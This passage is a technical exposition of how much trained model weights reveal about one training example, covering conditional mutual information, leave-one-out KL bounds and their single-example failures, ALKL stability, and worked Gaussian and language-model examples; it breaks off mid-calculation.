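# Bounding what a single training example reveals about learned weights: conditional mutual information and leave-one-out KL divergence

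## What one example reveals, and how information theory measures it

Training a machine learning model turns a dataset into a long list of numbers, called weights. How much the weights reveal about any single training example matters for privacy, because companies and researchers share weights trained on private records. It also matters for statistics, because a model that depends heavily on individual examples may do worse on new ones. More precisely, the question is how much someone could learn about one training example if they had the trained weights and all the other examples.

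A model's weights sometimes reveal the whole of a training example to an attacker who knows all the others. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) call this attacker an informed adversary, and built such attacks in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. The attack on logistic regression and similar models assumes they are trained to their exact optimum, where the gradients of the loss, one per example, sum to zero. The attacker can compute every gradient except the missing example's, so they find that one by subtraction and then solve for the record that produces it. Neural networks allow no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network that takes the weights of the first as input and outputs a guess at the missing record. It recovered faithful copies of training images from classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

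Almost no real attacker knows every record but one, and the paper concedes that its adversary is unrealistic. The paper assumes this much knowledge because a defence that works against such an adversary should also work against one who knows less. This is mostly right, with an exception discussed below.

An attack is evidence that information leaks, but it does not measure how much. Measuring the leak requires probability, and training is already random because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random, and some procedures add noise on purpose. *Information-theoretic analysis of stability and bias of learning algorithms* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats a learning algorithm as a random map from datasets to models. Given a dataset S of n examples Z_1, …, Z_n, training draws the weights W from a distribution Q_S. Training again on the same S with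 a new random seed gives another draw from Q_S.

This randomness helps hide the missing example to some extent. If training were deterministic, an attacker who had narrowed the missing example to two candidates could train on each and see which run reproduced the released weights. Knowing even part of the randomness can help an attacker. Balle and colleagues got much better reconstructions when the attacker knew the initial weights, even without knowing how training had sampled its batches.

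### Divergence, information and conditional information

The measure uses three standard definitions, which Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) give in much the same form in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*. All three use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. One bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.693 nats.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes. It is the expected log ratio of their probabilities, taken under the first:

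KL(P || Q) = E[ ln( P(w) / Q(w) ) ], with w drawn from P.

If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads three times in four, KL(P || Q) is 0.144 nats. KL(Q || P) is 0.131 nats, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is infinite when an event has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q.

Mutual information applies this to a pair of random quantities X and Y. It asks how far, on average, learning X shifts the distribution of Y:

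I(X; Y) = average over x of KL( Y given X = x || Y ).

Suppose a faulty copier reproduces a fair random bit X correctly three times in four. Without knowledge of X, the copy Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing X changes the odds to three to one that Y matches it, and the mutual information between X and Y is 0.131 nats. A perfect copier would give 0.693 nats. Mutual information is symmetric, so Y provides as much information about X as X does about Y.

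Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | V), is the mutual information of X and Y once V is known, averaged over the values of V. Suppose the copier has an indicator light V that is on half the time. When the light is on, the copy is perfect, and when it is off, the copier prints a random bit. The copy is still right three times in four overall. But someone who can see the light gets ln 2 nats from the copy when the light is on and nothing when it is off. The average is 0.347 nats, well over twice the information the same copy gives someone who cannot see the light.

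### Unique information

Now let the weights W play the part of the copy, the example Z_i the part of the original, and the rest of the dataset, S_-i, the part of the light. The conditional mutual information I(W; Z_i | S_-i) is the unique information of example i: what the weights tell about it to someone who knows all the others. Written as a divergence, with the examples drawn independently from one data distribution, it is

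I(W; Z_i | S_-i) = E[ KL(Q_S || P_-i) ], averaged over datasets S.

Q_S is the distribution of the weights after training on the actual dataset. P_-i, the resampled mixture, is the distribution of the weights after training on the same other n − 1 examples and a fresh i-th example drawn from the data distribution. It describes what someone who knows only S_-i should expect the weights to be. If Q_S is close to P_-i, the weights reveal little about which example was in the i-th place. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, derive the same identity for answers to database queries. The word "unique" comes from Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, who start from the pointwise unique information, which is KL(Q_S || P_-i) for one particular dataset and example, before any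 averaging.

A toy learner shows how pointwise unique information differs from its average. Let the dataset be three fair bits and let W be their majority. If the first two bits agree, they determine W, so Q_S and P_-i coincide and the pointwise unique information of the third bit is zero. If they disagree, the third bit determines W. Q_S then puts all its probability on one value, P_-i gives each value probability 1/2, and the divergence is ln 2. Each case happens half the time, so the unique information is 0.347 nats, the same as for the copier and for the same reason. No single dataset has that value, because W can fully reveal an example in one dataset and reveal nothing about it in another, and the average does not distinguish these cases.

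### Why the other examples have to be known

The conditioning is needed because the simpler quantity I(W; Z_i), which measures what the weights reveal about an example to someone who knows none of the others, can be zero even when someone who knows the others could recover the example exactly. Suppose Z_1 and Z_2 are independent fair bits and W is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Whatever Z_1 is, W is a fair coin, so I(W; Z_1) = 0, and likewise for Z_2. But anyone who knows Z_2 can work out Z_1 from W with certainty. Here Q_S is a single point, P_-1 is a fair coin, and I(W; Z_1 | Z_2) = ln 2, or one bit.

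The one-time pad, a cipher that adds a random key to a message, works on the same principle. Cuff and Yu use it to warn about releasing two answers from one database. If the first answer is the encrypted record and the second is the key, neither reveals anything by itself, but together they reveal the record.

For independent examples the gap between the two measures has an exact form, which follows from the chain rule for mutual information:

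I(W; Z_i | S_-i) = I(W; Z_i) + I(Z_i; S_-i | W).

The last term measures the dependence between originally independent examples that arises once the weights are known. It accounts for the entire bit in the exclusive-or example and 0.216 of the 0.347 nats in the majority vote. Because this term is never negative, knowing the other examples never makes the weights less revealing about an example when the data are independent. A limit on unique information therefore also limits what a less informed attacker learns about that example.

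The argument that defending against the informed adversary covers everyone else depends on the examples being independent. Cuff and Yu give the example of a database in which every entry is the same bit, and the curator publishes the average with a little noise. Someone who knows the other entries already knows the last one, so the conditional information is zero, while someone who knows no entries learns nearly a full bit about each. Duplicated records like these are not unusual. A unique information of zero therefore means only that the weights add nothing to what the other examples already reveal, which can be a great deal.

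### Where the measure comes from, and a second quantity with the same name

Raginsky and colleagues introduced the measure in 2016 as a form of stability. Following earlier work, they called an algorithm stable if its output does not depend too much on any one training example. They measured this dependence by averaging I(W; Z_i | S_-i) over the n examples. They aimed to bound the gap between performance on the training data and performance on new data.

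The older literature uses another name for this quantity. In the lecture *Information-Theoretic Notions of Stability. Differential Privacy*, Rakhlin (2018), who co-authored the 2016 paper, defines "erasure mutual information" as the sum of I(W; Z_i | S_-i) over all examples. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) call the same sum erasure information in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*. The word "erasure" seems to come from *The information lost in erasures*, in which Verdú and Weissman studied channels that erase individual symbols and defined erasure entropy as the sum of each variable's entropy given all the others. Similarly, I(W; Z_i | S_-i) measures how much the weights add towards restoring one erased example when the others are known.

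The 2016 definition assumes independent examples. In *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Feldman and Steinke (2017) required the average to stay small under every distribution of datasets, including those with dependent examples, so that the guarantee would hold across a series of analyses, each chosen after seeing the results of the last. Cuff and Yu also took the worst case over examples, which gave them a definition of privacy. Without such a worst case, unique information depends on the data distribution as much as on the training procedure, so the same procedure can have low unique information on one kind of data and high unique information on another.

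Anyone who searches for "conditional mutual information" in recent work on learning theory will mostly find something else. In the framework of Steinke and Zakynthinou, the analyst first draws a pool of 2n examples, arranged in n pairs, and tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The pool is known, the coin tosses are hidden, and the quantity of interest is what the weights reveal about the tosses:

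I(W; coin tosses | pool).

The abbreviation CMI usually refers to this. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) uses it in that sense, for information about the hidden choices given the candidates. A related measure, leave-one-out CMI (loo-CMI), measures information about which member of a known pool was left out of training.

Unique information measures how much the weights reveal about one example when the other examples are known. The pool version measures how much they reveal about which of two known candidates was used for training, for each of n pairs. A coin toss makes each choice and holds at most one bit, so the pool version can never exceed n ln 2 nats. Unique information has no such limit. For example, a learner that outputs its first training example reveals one bit in the pool version, but if that example is a real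 number from a continuous distribution, its unique information is infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou designed the pool version to avoid such infinite values, and their paper lists I(W; Z_i | S_-i) separately as a related approach. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues prove bounds with both quantities in one paper, so the formula is a more reliable way than the name to tell which is meant.

### Why it can rarely be computed

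Very little of this can be evaluated for a real network, mainly because sampling from the resampled mixture P_-i means retraining repeatedly with a different example in the i-th place. The reconstruction attack on neural networks already relies on this kind of retraining, since its second network learns from models trained on known stand-ins for the missing record. Estimating a divergence requires more retraining. A thousand replacement examples with a thousand random seeds each would take a million training runs for one example in one dataset, and the replacements would have to come from a data distribution that nobody has in full.

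Even a million training runs would yield only samples of weights, while computing the divergence requires the ratio of two probability densities in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights, often millions or more. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues cite both the computation needed for retraining and the number of dimensions as reasons for not computing the mixture directly.

Deterministic training causes a different problem. With the seed fixed, Q_S puts all its probability on a single point. Suppose the i-th example can take 256 equally likely values and each leads to different weights. Then the divergence is ln 256, about 5.5 nats, whether the weights change a lot or only in the last decimal place. With continuous data, it is typically infinite. Even a tiny change in the weights counts as full disclosure, because an observer with unlimited precision could decode it.

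Adding noise to the weights removes the infinities. Comparing Q_S with another distribution that depends only on S_-i avoids the mixture, and the obvious choice is the distribution of weights after training without the example. The resulting divergence, called the leave-one-out KL, needs no replacement examples, and its average is at least as large as the unique information.

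## Deriving the leave-one-out bound

Replacing the resampled mixture P_-i with something easier to compute changes the divergence, and the leave-one-out bound follows from an exact formula for that change. Fix the other examples S_-i, so that only the i-th example and the randomness of training still vary. Let q be a reference distribution, meaning any distribution over weights that depends only on S_-i. For any particular weights w, the log ratio of Q_S to q splits into two parts:

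ln( Q_S(w) / q(w) ) = ln( Q_S(w) / P_-i(w) ) + ln( P_-i(w) / q(w) ).

Taking the expectation of each term, with w drawn from Q_S, gives

KL(Q_S || q) = KL(Q_S || P_-i) + E[ ln( P_-i(w) / q(w) ) ].

The last term is negative for some datasets. It looks like a divergence but isn't one, because w is drawn from Q_S, while the numerator of the ratio is P_-i.

The next step is to average over the i-th example. Drawing Z_i from the data distribution and then drawing weights from Q_S is the same as drawing weights from P_-i, since that is how the mixture arises. After averaging, the w in the last term therefore comes from P_-i, and the term becomes a true divergence:

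average over Z_i of KL(Q_S || q) = average over Z_i of KL(Q_S || P_-i) + KL(P_-i || q).

Averaging over the other examples as well turns the first term on the right into the unique information:

E[ KL(Q_S || q) ] = I(W; Z_i | S_-i) + E[ KL(P_-i || q) ].

A divergence is never negative, so the left side is always at least the unique information. Choosing q = Q_-i, the distribution of the weights after training without the example, gives the leave-one-out bound:

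I(W; Z_i | S_-i) ≤ E[ KL(Q_S || Q_-i) ].

The identity has a counterpart in statistics. The mean squared distance from a set of points to any reference point equals their mean squared distance to their centre, plus the squared distance from the centre to the reference point. Here the points are the weight distributions for different values of Z_i, the centre is P_-i and the reference point is q. Choosing q = P_-i minimises the average divergence, and any other choice increases it by exactly KL(P_-i || q). For the leave-one-out bound, this increase depends on how much training without the example differs from training with a random one. The next section calculates it in a continuous model.

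Information theorists call the unconditional version of this result the golden formula. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) cites Csiszár and Körner for it, and *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) also uses the name. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) applies the formula to the whole dataset to bound I(W; S), the total information between weights and dataset, so its reference distribution cannot depend on any of the data. The leave-one-out bound applies the formula to a single example, so its reference distribution can use the other n − 1 examples and will usually be much closer to Q_S.

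### Conditions on the reference distribution

The reference distribution q must not depend on Z_i. Otherwise we could choose q = Q_S, which would make the KL divergence zero and wrongly imply that the weights reveal nothing about Z_i.

q must also give positive probability to every outcome that has positive probability under P_-i. Harutyunyan (2023) states this as an assumption of the bound in the doctoral thesis *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*. If q rules out an outcome that P_-i allows, then some values of Z_i lead to weights that are impossible under q. The average divergence is then infinite, so the bound holds only trivially.

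The majority vote from the previous section shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the first two bits disagree and the procedure runs without the third, so it has to break a tie. If it tosses a fair coin, Q_-i gives each outcome probability 1/2, as the resampled mixture does, and the bound is exact. If it always picks 0, Q_-i gives the outcome 1 zero probability, and the divergence is infinite when the third bit is 1. The unique information is 0.347 nats either way, because it depends only on what the procedure does with three bits. The bound also depends on what the procedure does with two, which may be an arbitrary detail of the code.

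### Choosing a reference distribution

Retraining without the example is the obvious choice when a training procedure accepts datasets of any size. It requires neither knowledge of the data distribution nor a choice of replacement example. It also tends to give a simpler distribution than the mixture. Harutyunyan plots both distributions for a small linear regression and explains that he replaces the mixture because its shape is more complicated.

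Some procedures need exactly n inputs, for instance because their settings assume a dataset of that size. For these, Feldman and Steinke fill the empty slot with a fixed dummy value and run the procedure as usual. The resulting distribution depends only on S_-i and a constant, so it qualifies as a reference. Because the dataset still has size n, the divergence reflects only the change of example and not the side effects of a smaller dataset. The dummy can be any value chosen without looking at Z_i, but a strange dummy moves the weights away from where ordinary examples would put them and loosens the bound. With a deterministic procedure, such a dummy can make the bound infinite. In the majority vote, a dummy of 0 has the same effect as breaking ties in favour of 0.

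A third option is to compare S with a dataset S′ in which a fresh draw from the data distribution replaces the i-th example. The divergence KL(Q_S || Q_S′) is the replace-one KL. Here the bound follows from convexity: the divergence from Q_S to an average of several distributions is at most the average of the divergences to each of them. Since P_-i is the average of Q_S′ over fresh draws,

KL(Q_S || P_-i) ≤ average over fresh draws of KL(Q_S || Q_S′).

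Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, based a privacy definition on this replace-one KL, averaged over datasets as well. They used the same convexity step to bound the information about a whole dataset by comparing the outputs on two independent datasets. They also proved that, for one family of randomised learners, the averaged replace-one KL equals the gap between the expected loss on new data and the expected loss on the training data, which makes it worth studying even where a tighter bound is available.

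Redrawing the example requires samples from the data distribution, which the other two options do not. On average, its bound is also never tighter than the bound from the best dummy. Each fresh draw acts as a dummy, so the redrawn bound is the average of the dummy bounds over dummies from the data distribution, and at least one dummy does as well as that average. However, the inequality above holds for every dataset when the example is redrawn, before averaging over Z_i, which is not true of the bounds from retraining without the example or from a fixed dummy.

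The reference can also be an average of the weight distributions from several dummies. The resulting bound is at most the average of the bounds from the individual dummies, again by convexity. With many dummies drawn from the data distribution, the reference approaches the resampled mixture itself, and the original difficulty of computing that mixture returns.

### Why the bound can fail for a single example

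The leave-one-out KL of a particular example can be smaller than its pointwise unique information. For example, suppose W is either 0 or 1, the other examples are fixed, and Z_i is a or b with equal chance. The probability that W = 1 is 0.9 after training with a, 0.1 after training with b, and 0.8 after training without Z_i. The divergences from Q_S to each reference, in nats, are as follows.

| Reference | Probability of W = 1 | Z_i = a | Z_i = b | Average |
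|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled mixture | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Trained without the example | 0.8 | 0.037 | 1.146 | 0.591 |
| Dummy value a | 0.9 | 0 | 1.758 | 0.879 |
| Example redrawn, averaged over draws | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.879 |

The first row gives the pointwise unique information, which is the same for both examples. The leave-one-out KL of a is a tenth of that, because training without the example happens to give nearly the same distribution as training with a. The leave-one-out KL of b is about three times its pointwise unique information. The bound holds on average, and the excess is KL(P_-i || Q_-i), in agreement with the identity (0.591 = 0.368 + 0.223). The leave-one-out KL minus the pointwise unique information is −0.331 for a and 0.778 for b, which averages to 0.223.

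If the dummy equals a, the divergence for a is zero because the procedure compares a dataset with itself, but the weights still reveal as much about a as before. Only the redrawn version is a valid bound in both columns.

Harutyunyan and colleagues, in their paper on smooth unique information, state the leave-one-out bound for one fixed example. The lemma they cite from their appendix is correct, but it concerns conditional KL divergence, which is by definition averaged over the conditioning variable. Here that variable is Z_i, and they drop the average when they apply the lemma to a particular dataset. Harutyunyan's thesis, two years later, corrects the statement by leaving Z_i random and explaining that the expected leave-one-out KL bounds the expected unique information. Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) still use the older version in *Laplace Sample Information*, where they justify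 the leave-one-out KL of a single example as an upper bound on its pointwise conditional mutual information with the weights.

This matters because both papers use leave-one-out scores to rank the examples in a dataset, for instance to find mislabelled ones. Such a ranking can be useful without a bound, and both papers report that mislabelled examples tend to score higher. But a low score does not guarantee that the weights reveal little about that example. In the table, a and b are equally exposed, yet the leave-one-out KL of b is 31 times that of a.

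Kaiser and colleagues give a second interpretation of the score, which does hold for each example separately. The leave-one-out KL is the expected weight of evidence, in the weights, that training used the example rather than that it did not. This is sensible to measure, but it concerns whether a known example was in the dataset, while unique information concerns which example was there.

The failure can be worst for unusual examples, which are often the ones whose privacy matters most. Suppose the weights contain a flag that is 1 if the i-th person has a rare condition and 0 otherwise, and that the procedure sets the flag by tossing a fair coin when that person's record is missing. Then Q_-i is a fair coin, and the leave-one-out KL is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for every possible record. If one person in a thousand has the condition, the pointwise unique information of a record with it is ln 1000,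 or 6.9 nats. The average pointwise unique information over all records is 0.008 nats, well below 0.693, so the bound on the average holds. A limit on the leave-one-out KL for every possible record therefore does not guarantee the same limit on each record's pointwise unique information.

Large failures are uncommon, however, and a short argument shows how uncommon. Call the amount by which the leave-one-out KL falls below the pointwise unique information the shortfall. By the second formula of this section, the shortfall equals the expected value of ln( Q_-i(w) / P_-i(w) ), with w drawn from Q_S. The exponential of an expected logarithm is at most the expected ratio itself. Averaged over Z_i, that expected ratio is at most 1, because the average weights each value of Q_-i(w) / P_-i(w) by P_-i(w), which cancels and leaves a sum of probabilities under Q_-i. So the exponential of the shortfall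 averages at most 1 over draws of the example, and by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average,

probability of a shortfall of t nats or more ≤ e^(−t).

A shortfall of 3 nats or more can therefore happen for at most 5% of draws. The rare-condition flag comes within a factor of two of the limit, so the limit can't be tightened much. This may be reassuring enough for someone studying a typical record, but it offers little reassurance to the one person in a thousand with the condition.

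### From KL stability to ALKL stability

The leave-one-out bound grew out of work on algorithmic stability, where researchers sought weaker conditions that still prevent overfitting. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Bassily and colleagues defined an algorithm as ε-KL-stable if the KL divergence between its output distributions is at most 2ε² for every pair of datasets that differ in one element. Pinsker's inequality uses KL divergence to bound differences in probability, so with this scaling, changing one element changes the probability of any event by at most ε. Feldman and Steinke state the condition with ε instead of 2ε². Wang and colleagues attribute the same idea, under the name KL-privacy, to Barber and Duchi.

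KL stability protects each example individually. If every replace-one KL is at most ε, then by the convexity argument above, the pointwise unique information of every example is also at most ε. But the condition must hold for every possible replacement, including very unlikely ones.

Feldman and Steinke found this too strict for the method they wanted to analyse, which answers questions about a dataset and adds noise in proportion to the spread of the data. A single extreme value could shift an answer by far more than that noise would hide. They therefore introduced average leave-one-out KL stability, or ALKL stability. An algorithm is ε-ALKL stable if, for every dataset S of n examples,

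(1/n) × [ KL(Q_S || Q_-1) + … + KL(Q_S || Q_-n) ] ≤ ε.

The definition removes an example instead of replacing it and averages over the examples in the dataset, but it must hold for every dataset. Wang and colleagues had averaged over datasets as well as examples. Feldman and Steinke rejected that option because the resulting guarantee does not extend to a series of analyses in which each depends on earlier results.

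A more general version of the definition allows any procedure that sees only S_-i to supply the reference distribution, and the procedure can differ for each i. The identity allows the same choice of q. Under this definition, KL stability, in the version with plain ε, implies ALKL stability with the same ε, because with a dummy in the i-th slot the two datasets differ in at most one element, so each term in the average is at most ε.

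To get from ALKL stability to unique information, Feldman and Steinke use a known fact about KL divergence: among all reference distributions, the mean of a family has the smallest average divergence from its members. This is the identity from the start of this section without the exact size of the remainder. They apply it for each fixed S_-i, with Z_i drawn from its conditional distribution given the other examples. The mixture is then the best reference, and putting Q_-i in its place can only increase the average divergence. An ε-ALKL stable algorithm therefore satisfies

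(1/n) × [ I(W; Z_1 | S_-1) + … + I(W; Z_n | S_-n) ] ≤ ε.

The definition of ALKL stability doesn't depend on a data distribution, so one calculation applies to every distribution, including those with dependent examples. For independent examples, the same paper also bounds the total information I(W; S) by nε.

*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) extends the definition to leaving out m examples. The extended definition compares the output on the full dataset with the output of a possibly different algorithm on a random subset of n − m examples, and ALKL stability is the case m = 1. It also leads to a bound on the information between a dataset and a series of analyses.

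Feldman and Steinke warn that ALKL stability is not a good definition of privacy, because the average can be low even when one person is badly exposed. With 1,000 examples and an average of 0.01 nats, the leave-one-out divergences sum to 10 nats, and all 10 may come from one person's example. This is harmless for generalisation, since a single example has little effect on the average loss over a large dataset.

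## Checking how tight the bound is

On average, the leave-one-out KL exceeds the unique information by KL(P_-i || Q_-i), so the bound is tight when these two distributions are close. They differ only in the random example that fills the i-th place under P_-i. That example may push the weights in a consistent direction, which separates the centres of the two distributions. It also spreads P_-i out, because different examples lead to different weights. If both effects are small compared with the randomness of training, the gap is close to zero. If a random example moves the weights much further than that randomness does, most of P_-i lies where Q_-i has almost no probability, and the gap is large.

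### A noisy average, worked in full

Let the examples be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, and let W be the average of the n examples plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s². Write m for the average of the other n − 1 examples. All three weight distributions are then Gaussian:

| Distribution of W | Centre | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Q_S, trained on everything | ((n − 1)m + Z_i)/n | s² |
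| P_-i, example redrawn | ((n − 1)m + μ)/n | s² + v/n² |
| Q_-i, example left out | m | s² |

One number controls the results:

r = v/(n²s²).

This is the variance that one random example contributes to W, divided by the variance of the noise.

The calculation needs the KL divergence between two Gaussians with different variances, which Feldman and Steinke give in their paper on adaptive data analysis. For centres a and b and variances σ² and τ², it is

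(a − b)²/(2τ²) + ½[ σ²/τ² − 1 − ln(σ²/τ²) ].

The first term comes from the distance between the centres and the second from the difference in spread. Applied to Q_S and P_-i, the formula gives the pointwise unique information:

KL(Q_S || P_-i) = (Z_i − μ)²/(2n²s²(1 + r)) + ½[ ln(1 + r) − r/(1 + r) ].

The average of (Z_i − μ)² is v, so the first term averages to ½r/(1 + r) and cancels the last one:

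unique information = ½ ln(1 + r).

The leave-one-out KL is simpler because Q_S and Q_-i have the same variance. Their centres differ by (Z_i − m)/n, so the divergence is (Z_i − m)²/(2n²s²). The difference Z_i − m has variance v + v/(n − 1), or vn/(n − 1), which gives

mean leave-one-out KL = ½ r n/(n − 1).

For the replace-one KL, the centres differ by (Z_i − Z_i′)/n, where Z_i′ is the fresh draw. The variance of Z_i − Z_i′ is 2v, so

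mean replace-one KL = r.

With 100 examples of variance 1, the values in nats are:

| Noise s | r | Unique information | Mean leave-one-out KL | Mean replace-one KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00498 | 0.00505 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.347 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 2.31 | 50.5 | 100 |

One example contributes a standard deviation of 0.01 to the average. When the noise is ten times larger, the leave-one-out bound is 1.5% above the true value. When the two are equal, the bound is 46% above the true value, and when the noise is ten times smaller, it is 22 times the true value.

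The bound grows in proportion to r, while the true value grows in proportion to ln(1 + r). The two nearly agree when r is small, because ln(1 + r) is then close to r. When r is large, cutting the noise tenfold lets an observer read about one more decimal digit of Z_i from W, which adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the true value. The same cut multiplies the leave-one-out KL by a hundred, because the KL measures how implausible the observed W would be if the example had been missing, and this depends on the squared distance between the two centres in units of noise.

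The gap itself averages

r/(2(n − 1)) + ½[ r − ln(1 + r) ],

where the first term comes from the centres and the second from the spread. At s = 0.001 the spread accounts for 47.7 of the 48.2 nats. With heavy noise the centres matter more, and they keep the bound about 1/(n − 1) too high in relative terms however much noise there is. For 100 examples that is 1%.

The replace-one bound is never this tight. With heavy noise it is twice the unique information, because the random replacement is typically as far from the mean as the real example. Wang and colleagues derive the exact excess for the version of this bound that redraws the whole dataset. The excess is the log of the average density minus the average log density, with both averages taken over fresh datasets. It is zero only if all those datasets give the same density at the weights that training produces.

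### Heavy noise is not always enough

The centres nearly coincide in this model because the average divides by the number of examples present. Suppose the procedure instead divides the sum of the examples by n even when only n − 1 are present. Leaving one out then lowers the centre by Z_i/n, and the mean leave-one-out KL becomes ½r(1 + μ²/v). If the examples are heights with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, this mean KL is 145r. The unique information is still ½ ln(1 + r), so with heavy noise the bound is about 290 times the unique information. Almost all of the divergence comes from someone being missing, which reveals nothing about that person's height.

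Filling the empty slot with the average of the other heights brings the bound back to ½ r n/(n − 1).

### Typical examples and outliers

The leave-one-out KL can be zero even when the weights reveal something about the example. If Z_i equals the average of the other examples, removing it leaves the average unchanged, so Q_S and Q_-i are identical. The pointwise unique information is still positive. When that average also equals the population mean, the pointwise unique information is ½[ ln(1 + r) − r/(1 + r) ], or 0.097 nats at r = 1. Someone who knows the other examples and sees W learns that Z_i is probably not an outlier.

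With the same other examples and r = 1, the leave-one-out KL is lower than the pointwise unique information for the 47% of examples within 0.62 standard deviations of the mean, by at most 0.097 nats. Outliers more than offset this difference. An example three standard deviations from the mean has a leave-one-out KL of 4.5 nats and a pointwise unique information of 2.35 nats.

### How the data change the gap

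The formulas for the mean leave-one-out and replace-one KL use only the variance of the examples, so they hold for any distribution with variance v. The unique information also depends on the shape of the distribution, and it is largest for Gaussian examples because a Gaussian has the greatest entropy for a given variance. For other distributions with the same variance, the bound is unchanged and the unique information can only be lower. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) applies the same maximum-entropy property to a hidden sign observed through Gaussian noise, and bounds the information by the same half logarithm.

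Suppose each example is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variance is still 1, and the two bounds in the table do not change. The unique information is 0.00498 nats at s = 0.1 and 0.337 at s = 0.01, close to the Gaussian values, but at s = 0.001 it is 0.693 instead of 2.31. It cannot exceed the example's entropy, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* proves more generally that the information about a discrete input approaches the input's entropy as the noise goes to zero. The leave-one-out KL grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

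The bound can be infinite even when the unique information is finite. With deterministic training on discrete data, the unique information is at most the entropy of one example, but the leave-one-out KL is infinite whenever removing an example changes the weights. Heavy-tailed data can make the KL infinite even when training is noisy. For example, if the examples follow a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, the mean leave-one-out KL of the noisy average is infinite at every noise level, although the unique information is finite.

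An infinite bound can still be tight, because deterministic training on continuous data usually makes the unique information infinite too. For example, *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) describes a learner whose output, the smallest positive example in its training set, has infinite mutual information with the dataset.

A better reference distribution cannot lower a value that is already correct, but a different quantity may be much smaller. For the noiseless Gaussian average, *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* (2020) gives the information about one example when the others are unknown as ½ ln(n/(n − 1)). For 100 examples, this is 0.005 nats.

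### Many weights

With more than one weight, the gap depends on how an example's effect is spread across them. Suppose each example is a list of 10,000 independent numbers of variance 1, and training averages 100 such lists with noise of 0.1 on every coordinate. The divergences of independent coordinates add, so the mean leave-one-out KL is 10,000 × 0.00505, or 50.5 nats. The unique information is 49.8 nats. The single average with noise of 0.001 has the same leave-one-out KL, but its unique information is only 2.31 nats.

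The bound can therefore be tight even when its value is large. Its tightness depends on whether the example's effect stands out from the noise in any single direction. Small effects in very many directions can add up to a lot of information, which the bound then measures well. The bound is loose when a divergence of the same size comes from a large effect in one direction, because the weights then contain much less information about the example.

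### Two experiments

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the two quantities in their paper on smooth unique information. They generated two classes of 40 points each in the plane and trained a linear regression on all 80 by stochastic gradient descent, with batches of five, a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 passes over the data. For one point, the pointwise unique information was about 1.3 and the leave-one-out KL about 3.0. They give no unit, but the ratio of 2.3 doesn't depend on it. The result is reassuring for a model trained in the ordinary way, but it is weak evidence about the bound in general. The inequality need not hold for a single example in a single dataset, and a linear model in the plane has only a handful of weights.

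A more recent experiment uses the replace-one KL at a range of noise levels in a small language model. In *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model can leak a fact from a single training record. They froze Pythia-70M, an open language model with about 70 million weights, and fitted a small add-on with 2,048 adjustable coefficients. They did this twice, on texts that differed only in whether one record gave a fictitious person's year of death as 2031 or 2041. The fitting was deterministic, so the KL divergence between the two results was infinite, even though a choice between two years can carry at most ln 2 nats of information.

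They then added Gaussian noise to the coefficients, at seven levels chosen so that the divergence between the two noisy versions ranged from 0.0078 to 32 nats. At each level they trained a classifier to guess the year from the model's internal representation of a text that did not mention it. The classifier's accuracy gives a lower bound on the information in the weights through Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate of a guess to the remaining uncertainty. The true amount is easy to calculate because this is the ±1 example at a different scale. If the two years are equally likely, a fresh draw repeats the actual year half the time, so the mean replace-one KL is half the divergence between the two versions.

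| Divergence between versions | Mean replace-one KL | Unique information | Best lower limit from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.633 | 0.184 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.693 | 0.507 |

At the lowest noise, the guesses were right 96.4% of the time and the bound was 23 times the true value. When the true value is unknown, a successful attack is useful because it gives a lower limit to compare with the bound. But a poor attack may only mean that the attacker missed information in the weights. For example, at a divergence of 8 nats, the best classifier tested was right 81.3% of the time, while the best possible guess from the weights would be right 97.7% of the time.

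The experiment also shows that making the bound tight can badly damage the model. Even at 32 nats, where the bound was loosest, the noise had raised the model's average loss on held-out text from 5.52 to 12.20 per token. Getting the bound close to the true value would have taken far more noise. Murugaboopathy and colleagues added the same amount of noise to every coefficient, and noise that spares the important ones might do less damage.

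### Bringing the reference distribution closer to the mixture

Instead of adding noise, one can lower the bound by improving the reference distribution, which leaves training unchanged. The bound falls by the same number of nats as the KL divergence between the mixture and the reference.

In the noisy average, the main defect of Q_-i is that it is too narrow. Keeping its centre at m and widening its variance from s² to s² + v/n² gives an average of

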